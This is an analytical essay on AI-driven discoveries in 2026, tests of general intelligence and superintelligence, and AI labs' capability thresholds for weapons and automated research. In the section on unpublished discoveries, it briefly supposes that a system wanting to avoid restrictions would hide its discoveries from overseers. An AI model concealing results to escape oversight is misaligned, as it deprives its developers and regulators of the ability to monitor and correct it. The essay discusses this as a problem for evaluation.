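Outsiders can check more of the evidence for TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, take an openly available language model and keep training it on a single unsolved problem. It makes 512 attempts, learns mostly from the best ones, and repeats this 50 times, at a cost of about $500. Ordinary training rewards good average performance, but here a thousand failures don't matter if one attempt sets a record. They report new records on five problems:

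| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Program for one step of AlphaFold on an A100 processor (microseconds) | 4,531 | None | 2,198 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
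| Removing noise from data on single cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

It failed to set records on a second autocorrelation inequality, on packing circles into a square, and on a program for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the inequality, it beat the best human result but not AlphaEvolve's, so whether it made a discovery there depends on which date's record the evaluator uses.

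Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any score above the previous best, so the contest result counts even though it is only 0.01% better. The AlphaFold program is more impressive because it takes less than half as long as the best human entry. The contest's organisers reviewed the program and found that its strategy was similar to the best human one but better executed. The program is therefore a real improvement, but a doubtful example of a non-obvious one. On the overlap problem, 25,600 independent attempts without extra training also beat AlphaEvolve's record, so repetition alone was enough for at least one discovery.

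### Security and cryptography

Software flaws are the clearest example of AI discovery in large numbers. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the study that METR published in August 2026, counted the flaws that widely used programs had disclosed:

| Program | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
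| The Firefox browser | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

At those rates, cURL would disclose about 8 times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025, and OpenSSL about 11 times as many. METR confirmed AI's role in 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. Flaws credited to AI account for only a small share of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft.

Software flaws are easy to verify, because a program's maintainers can reproduce a flaw before they fix it. AI systems sometimes find them with very little human help. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

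The discoveries vary much more in value and non-obviousness. Of the 15 cURL flaws with an AI credit, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck found that recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. That gap could narrow, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Finding a flaw in heavily audited software is good evidence of unusual skill, but many other flaws were in code that nobody had read carefully before.

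Weaknesses in standard cryptography are hard to find because specialists attack these systems for years before and after people adopt them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported no immediate threat to the public and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. According to the news site The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency's check meets the verification condition because it doesn't depend on trusting the system, but outside specialists can't judge how far the work went beyond routine without the withheld details.

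### Biology and medicine

Work on an antivenom in October 2026 shows how much of a biology project an AI system can now carry out. According to Thompson, a five-person investment research firm with almost no background in biology gave an internal Claude model a 35-page prompt. The model started more than 300 copies of itself to read papers, run protein-design software and prepare an order for the laboratory. It also emailed questions to a scientist at the manufacturer. The computing took 64 hours and cost $49,997.

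The laboratory made 211 of the designs, and 17 of them (8%) bound their targets. Together, those 17 bound four of the five scorpion toxins, and the best two bound about as tightly as known antibodies. An antivenom must both bind a toxin and stop it from doing harm in a living body, so the improvement so far is a set of promising molecules. The model relied on existing design software, so a protein engineer with the same computers might have produced something similar.

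Claude helped Anthropic's biology laboratory obtain the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from a simple organism. Vaults are hollow protein barrels found in almost every human cell, and nobody knows what they do. Claude searched 15 billion proteins to find candidates in bacteria and the viruses that infect them, designed the DNA and analysed the microscope images. It also suggested a change that the team doubted, but the change cut sample preparation from three days to 90 minutes. In the finished structure, Claude noticed an unknown molecule in each of the 96 copies of the protein.

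The project took less than four months, and nobody on the team had previously worked in structural biology. People ran the experiments and Claude supplied much of the expertise, so both deserve credit. The best evidence that Claude contributed more than routine work is its suggestion that was doubted, because the team would probably not have tried it on their own.

The third case has reached a patient. A company called Radical Numerics used its Omnii-1 model to redesign a virus that kills bacteria, for someone with an infection that had resisted antibiotics and every existing virus of this kind. Of the model's designs with 11 to 15 changes, 69.9% still worked, compared with 4.8% when the changes were random. About a third of all the designs (2,161 of 6,694) beat the natural virus, and a mixture of them killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. These results are good evidence that the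 designs work in the laboratory, but one patient without a comparison group isn't enough to tell how well the treatment works in people.

### AI research

AI systems also speed up the research that produces them. According to Thompson's summary, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

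Staff estimated that an internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are compatible, because writing code quickly doesn't help much if the work then has to wait for something else. One researcher told METR that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and computing power. The discovery criterion requires ideas, so a large speed-up in coding is weak evidence of discovery. METR did find "signs of life" for AI contributing to training entirely by itself.

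Researchers at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small language model by editing its internal numbers directly, without training. Astra traced a fault that made the small model repeat itself, changed 0.016% of the numbers, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Alex Krentsel, a researcher at Berkeley and Google, independently reproduced the findings, but saw the ability only in the latest models. Nobody has shown that the method works on networks as large as Astra.

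### Whether discovery as a whole has sped up

Individual successes can mislead if people hear only about the best ones. METR's August study avoided this by looking at how fast whole fields were progressing, regardless of who made the discoveries. It found that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply and progress in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, with no clear change in optimisation.

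For mathematics, METR used lists of problems that people had drawn up in advance. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from five such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is weak evidence of their worth. For optimisation, METR followed seven long-running records. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013, and the commercial solver Gurobi gained only 0.6% in its 2025 release, after 13.1% the year before. METR found this puzzling because TTT-Discover had set several records for a few hundred dollars each.

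*How much has discovery accelerated?* offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent far more on AI searches for software flaws than on other discoveries.
- Some problems may suit language models better, or their developers may have trained them more heavily on those problems.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially those that improve AI.
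- Poor data may hide an acceleration that has really happened.

The secrecy explanation gained support in October, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI had unpublished discoveries in "many different fields" outside mathematics. But secrecy can't explain the case of Stockfish, because anyone may improve it and no company gains much by hiding a better chess program. Lack of interest is a more plausible explanation there.

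The mathematical part of the study was out of date within three months. It listed six Millennium Prize Problems as open, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Alpöge's Riemann proof have since settled two of them. The Riemann hypothesis also appears on the older lists by David Hilbert and Stephen Smale, so the numbers of open problems on those lists have changed too. The matrix multiplication exponent was one of the seven optimisation records, and METR saw no acceleration in it. In October it fell by 0.12, about 50 times as much as in all previous improvements after 2010 combined, and the November proof shows that it cannot fall further. The finding of no acceleration may still hold for software in practical use.

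### Scoring the domains

A loose version of the discovery criterion might count results from all AI systems over two years and require one qualifying result in each of three domains (m = 1, k = 3). A result would qualify if it beat the best human work and the system contributed the main idea. A strict version might count results from a single model over one year and require ten in each of three domains. A result would qualify only if outsiders could check it, people supplied no expert ideas, and a team of specialists would not have reached it by routine work.

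| Domain | Improvement | Non-obvious | Verified | Valuable | Attributable to AI | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes, often in Lean | Yes, mainly to specialists | Mostly | Pass | Probably a pass |
| Algorithms and engineering | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Security and cryptography | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Pass | Unclear |
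| Biology and medicine | Yes | Sometimes | In the laboratory | Potentially | Partly | Pass | Fail |
| AI research | Probably | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Fail |

AI systems as a group pass the loose version with four domains, but no single model passes the strict one, which requires three. Mathematics is the only domain that probably meets the strict version, since Astra alone had ten major results by the summer. Even if security also qualified, that would make only two. The list of domains favors AI systems because it includes only those in which people have reported AI discoveries. Adding economics or public policy would not help any system pass.

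Pooling discoveries from different systems makes the record look much broader. OpenAI's models proved most of the theorems, Omnii-1 designed the viruses, and AlphaEvolve improved Google's software. Omnii-1 can't prove theorems, so its success isn't evidence of how broad a system that can prove them is. Claude has the broadest record of any name here, with the Riemann proof, the vault structure, the antivenom proteins and many software flaws. But "Claude" covers several models that Anthropic built months apart, and each would have to qualify separately.

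### Has superintelligence arrived?

Some people think superintelligence already exists. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that computers already had superhuman speed and memory, and that language models added the only things they lacked, roughly human-level language and flexible reasoning. Together, these abilities let AI do things no person can, such as read a whole scientific literature in minutes. Smith accepts that AI's abilities are uneven but thinks people's are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans in some tests, yet we still consider humans intelligent.

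Smith's argument rests on what AI can do. When he wrote it, solutions to minor Erdős problems were still the main mathematical evidence, and he was unsure whether AI was already accelerating science. The autumn proofs strengthen his case, at least for mathematics. In a later post, Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour and then to one's ten smartest friends. This compares the model with individuals, as Good's definition does, but conversation tests only some of the abilities Good had in mind.

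Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics used to name warning signs that would make them worry, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He complains that now that the signs have appeared, some sceptics ask for new ones. He is right that a standard is of little use if people change it whenever a system meets it. But solving a famous problem was a sign that people should take AI seriously, not a definition of superintelligence.

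Part of the opposing case is that AI had not yet changed the world much. Smith himself observed in mid-2026 that most people still lived much as before, with no large disruption to employment and decent but unremarkable productivity growth. This is weak evidence about what AI systems can do, because regulation, habit and slow investment can delay the effects of any technology.

A better objection is that AI excels in a particular kind of domain. Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has arrived but has turned out to be "kind of incremental", points out that mathematics and programming have problems that can be solved by reasoning and answers that people can check. Much of the world is chaotic, and a better reasoner can't work out facts that nobody has measured. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting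 events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and suggests that intelligence itself has an upper limit, which people with good tools may already be approaching.

If they are right, no system will ever far exceed humans in virtually all domains, however capable it becomes. That would be a reason to amend the usual definition, as Yudkowsky does by counting optimal performance as sufficient where nobody could do much better. A system would then have to match the best possible forecasts instead of greatly beating human ones. But it would still have to demonstrate this in each domain. The discoveries of 2026 show only that AI is superhuman at much of mathematics and very strong in several other fields. Nobody has yet shown that a system meets the usual definition.

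## Whether discovery shows general intelligence

Superintelligence covers virtually all domains, so discoveries are a sign of it only if they reveal general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have proposed several direct measures of this ability, none of which is based on discoveries. These measures can rank the same systems differently.

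### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. It observes an environment, acts, and receives rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

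Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward at weight 1/2 | Reward at weight 1/4 | Reward at weight 1/8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Brilliant but weak at simple things | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The generalist wins narrowly. With a reward of 0.57 in each environment, it would score 0.499 and lose, because the specialist excels in the environment with the most weight. A specialist that excelled only in the most complex environment would score just 0.125. Deep Blue is roughly like this second specialist, since chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked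 it.

The weights reward agents that prefer simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An agent that bets on the simpler rule will do better on average if simpler environments count for more.

Complexity is different from difficulty. A detailed world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. A game that rewards a valid proof of Goldbach's conjecture has a fairly short description, but centuries may pass before anyone wins it. Running a hospital would take far longer to describe, so the formula can give some famous mathematical problems more weight than ordinary work.

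Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests favouring environments that are quick to compute over those that are short to describe. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

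Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as a guide to what "more intelligent" means. They suggest that the sum could cover only tasks of current or future human interest if all computable tasks seem too many. Someone would then have to choose those tasks, just as someone must choose the domains for the discovery criterion.

### Learning efficiently

In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how skilled it is. In simplified form, his measure is an average over tasks of

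difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game whose difficulty is 60, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice, so its intelligence score is 60 ÷ (10 + 10) = 3. The other needs 590 units of practice, so its score is 60 ÷ (10 + 590) = 0.1. The two are equally good at the game, but the first is 30 times as intelligent on this measure.

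Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to test general intelligence. ARC Prize, which organises them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the third set of puzzles, a system plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% by 17 November.

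The software around the model makes a large difference to its score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning between turns, the same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score in November also needed this kind of software.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but the action count leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula because it excludes what the model learned in training. People also bring years of experience to the games, though of a different kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of AGI. He expects many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks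 and the best performance where answers are easy to verify.

### Percentiles and ten abilities

Google DeepMind researchers have graded AI by the share of skilled people it outperforms over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their scale has five levels above no AI at all:

- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
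- **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

The tasks include planning and judging one's own work. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of the paper still put AI at the emerging level. A system that found a proof no mathematician could find would earn the top grade in mathematics, but its general grade would stay the same if it was weak elsewhere.

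*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities, each worth ten points, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
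| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the systems that made that autumn's discoveries have no official scores.

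In Hendrycks and colleagues' score, mathematics means arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks in it, so a system with the same marks that went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score this way to measure what educated individuals can commonly do, not their combined expertise. A score of 100 would therefore establish generality at the human level but would not measure how far above that level a system was.

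The score of zero for storing memories reflects the most serious gap, because a system must learn continually to build up a career's worth of expertise. But a research system can keep notes in files and reread them, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that outside software can make up for a good deal of what a model lacks.

### Compression as a test of superintelligence

SuperARC is designed to test for superintelligence. It is based on the idea that understanding data means finding a short program that reproduces it and predicts what comes next. For example, the sequence 0101010101 can be shortened to "write 01 five times". King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported that leading language models were "still far from AGI or ASI".

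Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in 2026, gave models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that generates each one. They calculate

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ ÷ 10 + δ₃ρ₃ ÷ 100

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real formula, ρ₂ the share for which it correctly listed the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share for which it just copied the sequence out. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the answers of that type compress the data.

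GPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence by listing positions, with δ₂ at 0.419, and so scored 0.042, the best of any language model. GPT-4o mini copied everything and scored 0.008. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got every sequence wrong and scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method scored a perfect 1.

These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. The perfect score follows from the test's design, because the method that earned it also supplies the test's measure of complexity. The ranking also places a small model that only copies above much stronger ones. Copying ten or twenty digits is so easy that the newer models' zeros may reflect how they interpreted the request. When Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added sequences of whole numbers, the language models did considerably better. The researchers attribute this to memorised sequences and prefer the binary results,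 which is a fair precaution but excludes the material on which the models did best. They accept that a system could excel at the test and still have no common sense or goal-directed behaviour.

Another weakness of sequence puzzles is that several rules may fit the same terms. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a later test, addresses this by using a language model to measure the length of each rule's description in bits. One item takes the first three letters of each month's name spelt backwards and appends the month's number, so March gives "hcr3". The shortest description takes 128.3 bits, and the item would not qualify if a rival rule took less than about 149. This makes the expected answer much less arbitrary, though spotting such rules is only a small part of research.

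### Discovery without generality

A system might meet the discovery criterion and still lack general intelligence. The easiest way to look for such a system is to start with things that make discoveries without being minds.

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and antibiotics. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser at ordinary temperatures, while factories need several hundred degrees. These are excellent solutions in many fields, and engineers often copy them. But natural selection can't accept a task or plan ahead. Each step has to work well enough for the organism to survive, which is why the human eye has nerve fibres in front of its light-sensitive cells and a blind spot where they leave. Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

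A short period T excludes natural selection in the wild, which usually needs thousands or millions of years. Chemists use artificial selection to improve enzymes within months, but they choose the goal and decide which variants survive, so they get much of the credit under strict attribution.

A market makes qualifying discoveries every year, in almost every domain, and no time limit excludes it. Its discoveries come from the people and companies in it, so whether it qualifies depends mostly on the attribution condition. The market itself adds coordination. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know why it is scarce. No single planner could easily do this, but a market can't take an exam or decide to pursue a different goal.

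A market's discoveries still come from general intelligence, because the people in it are generally intelligent. Software might make discoveries in many domains without it. A company could put ten narrow systems behind one chat window, one for proteins, another for proofs and so on, and the bundle could pass in all ten domains. An evaluator could detect this by keeping some domains secret until the company had frozen the system. The bundle would fail in a field that none of its systems covered, while a general system would have a reasonable chance of learning it.

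**Exhaustive search** can in principle prove every provable theorem by listing all strings of symbols and running each through a proof checker. With 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10^169 strings of length 100. A computer checking a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35. Any realistic budget B therefore rules out exhaustive search.

If computation is unlimited, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. AIXI is itself a kind of exhaustive search, so by this measure, searching without limit is not evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. The proof-lister differs from AIXI because someone has to give it a checker for each domain, whereas AIXI learns from its own experience what earns a reward.

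A lookup table like Ned Block's imaginary Blockhead could contain a proof of every theorem on an evaluator's list. It would answer at once with almost no computation, so neither T nor B excludes it. But somebody must have found the proofs to put them in the table, and under attribution, the credit goes to whoever found them. If the entries were random and happened to be right, the table would still deserve no credit for skill.

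The measures disagree most sharply about lookup tables. Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a large enough table would score as highly as the agent whose responses it stored. On Chollet's measure, the table would score close to zero because its prior knowledge is enormous and it never has to generalise. SuperARC penalises copied answers for a similar reason, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues admit that some of their own methods can look like a giant lookup table of tiny programs. They argue that their main method differs because it combines such programs into new explanations.

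A brilliant system that fails at easy tasks is the hardest case for the criterion, because no limit on time, budget or attribution excludes it. The criterion counts only successes, so a system can pass while failing any number of tasks outside the k domains.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such failures. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants.

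*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%. The same model has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and an earlier Astra had settled ten major mathematical problems by the summer.

The exam probably makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, and only if the failure would seem shocking. A tired person would also miscount mugs occasionally. Consistency is a demanding standard too, because a model with no particular blind spot that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

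About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Poor sight is compatible with great general intelligence. Leonhard Euler was almost completely blind for his last 17 years and remained one of the most productive mathematicians in history. The visual errors are therefore weaker evidence against generality than frequent failures in simple reasoning would be. They still matter for a definition that covers virtually all domains, because surgery, driving and much laboratory work depend on reliable sight.

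How much these failures lower a system's general intelligence depends on the measure. With Hendrycks and colleagues' equal weights, a total failure of vision lowers the score by ten points out of 100. Legg and Hutter's formula could lower it much more if the failures were in simple environments. In the three-environment example, the agent that is perfect in the two more complex environments but fails completely in the simplest scores 0.375, well below the mediocre generalist.

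### Generality without discovery

Most people are generally intelligent but never make a discovery that would qualify. A system at the level of a well-educated adult probably wouldn't either, unless it worked unusually fast or ran as many copies. Failing the criterion is therefore no evidence against general intelligence at the human level. Failure is harder to explain in a system far above that level, but three kinds of superintelligent system could still fail.

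A superintelligent system without instruments would fail a test based on discovery if most of the domains were experimental. An intellect far beyond ours, living in 1500 with only pen and paper, could have transformed mathematics, but it could not have seen the moons of Jupiter or sequenced a gene.

Legg and Hutter make a similar distinction between intelligence and success. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" receives the note, so a sensible player has learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth round. But the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. An intelligent choice is the one most likely to work given what one knows, but it leads to a discovery only if it does work. An evaluator can reduce this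 problem by giving every system the same laboratory and counting enough results for luck to even out.

A superintelligent system might make discoveries and keep them secret. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, worked out the law of force between electric charges before Coulomb, whose name it now bears, but never published it. James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879, nearly 70 years after his death. Until then, anyone judging Cavendish by his verified discoveries would have badly underrated him. An AI company may keep discoveries secret for commercial reasons, and a system that wanted to avoid restrictions would also have reason to hide them. Confidential inspection can deal with a company's secrecy if the inspectors see the results, but it doesn't help much if the system never writes them down.

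Finally, a field may have nothing left to improve. In 2007 computer scientists proved that perfect play in draughts on an 8 × 8 board leads to a draw, so no future system can find a better result for either side. The matrix multiplication exponent is now also settled, at exactly 9/4, and a future superintelligence could not improve on it. In a field where every question was settled, a superintelligence would earn no credit. Evaluators could replace such fields with unfinished ones, or withhold the answers as the Einstein test does.

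### Three ways to read the criterion

The discovery criterion could define superintelligence, be a sufficient condition for it, or only provide evidence of it. The cases affect these readings differently.

| Case | Full definition | Sufficient condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Survives if T is short and attribution strict | Survives if T is short and attribution strict | Survives |
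| Market | Survives if attribution is strict | Survives if attribution is strict | Survives |
| Bundle of narrow systems | Fails | Fails, unless some domains are secret | Survives, but weaker |
| Exhaustive search | Survives if B is limited | Survives if B is limited | Survives |
| Lookup table | Survives if attribution is strict | Survives if attribution is strict | Survives |
| Brilliant system that fails at easy things | Fails if the failures are broad | Fails if the failures are broad | Survives, but weaker |
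| Mind without instruments | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Mind that never publishes | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Field with nothing left to improve | Fails | Survives | Survives |

The full definition can also classify two identical systems differently, because an exact copy of a system that passes has not discovered anything yet. Crediting the copy with the original's discoveries would avoid this, but it would concede that the discoveries matter because of the ability that produced them.

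The sufficient condition is more useful, since a regulator could act on a pass without waiting for further proof. But it needs fixing, because a system can have a superb record in ten domains and be incompetent in ninety others. One fix is to add a minimum standard on ordinary tasks. If the rule required 99% on Humanity's First Exam under the consistency condition, even the best current model would fail, at 92.4%. That minimum would be too high for a law about dangerous systems, because a system that fails at some simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs, may still be able to break into a power grid.

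If discoveries are treated as evidence of general intelligence, nobody has to set a single minimum. A regulator can combine the record of discoveries with results on unfamiliar games, elementary questions and secret domains, and weigh each by how often narrower systems produce the same result. The proofs of 2026 are very strong evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that the same systems could run a clinical trial or negotiate a treaty.

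## Capability thresholds in laboratory policies, laws and contracts

Companies and regulators often have to act before a system has made any discoveries. Many use a capability threshold, which is a level of ability set in advance at which a safeguard, rule or prohibition takes effect. Drink-driving laws similarly address the ability to drive safely by letting police test drivers' breath and penalise anyone over a limit. Some drivers are dangerous below the limit, but having one lets police act before a crash.

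A capability threshold for AI needs a named ability, a test, a trigger and a consequence. Suppose a company worries that a model could help novices make a nerve agent. It gives a harmless practice task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and decides to block chemistry questions if the model at least doubles the success rate. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the model crosses the threshold. If the company had set the trigger at a tripling, the model would not have crossed it.

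### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each level of ability came with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. The company argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards that Anthropic doesn't yet match.

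Two of the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to take a new weapon from design through release. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. CB-2 compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline is tied to a date, as in DeepMind's definition of ASI.

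The threshold for AI research has two alternative triggers. Anthropic's models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, and gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year. Together these give a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings the gains of two:

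9 × 9 = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools double it back to the old rate. AI would be making a large difference, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate gives less reason to expect that. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

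OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in frameworks they published in 2025.

| Framework | AI research | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles | Helps people with basic training make known weapons (CB-1), or replaces rare experts in making new ones (CB-2) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant ("High"), or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 ("Critical") | Helps novices create known threats ("High"), or enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one ("Critical") |
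| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |

The companies use different baselines and levels, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. If AI tripled the pace of progress, for instance, it would meet Anthropic's requirement of a doubling but not OpenAI's of a fivefold speed-up.

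### Whether AI research has doubled in speed

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

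In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

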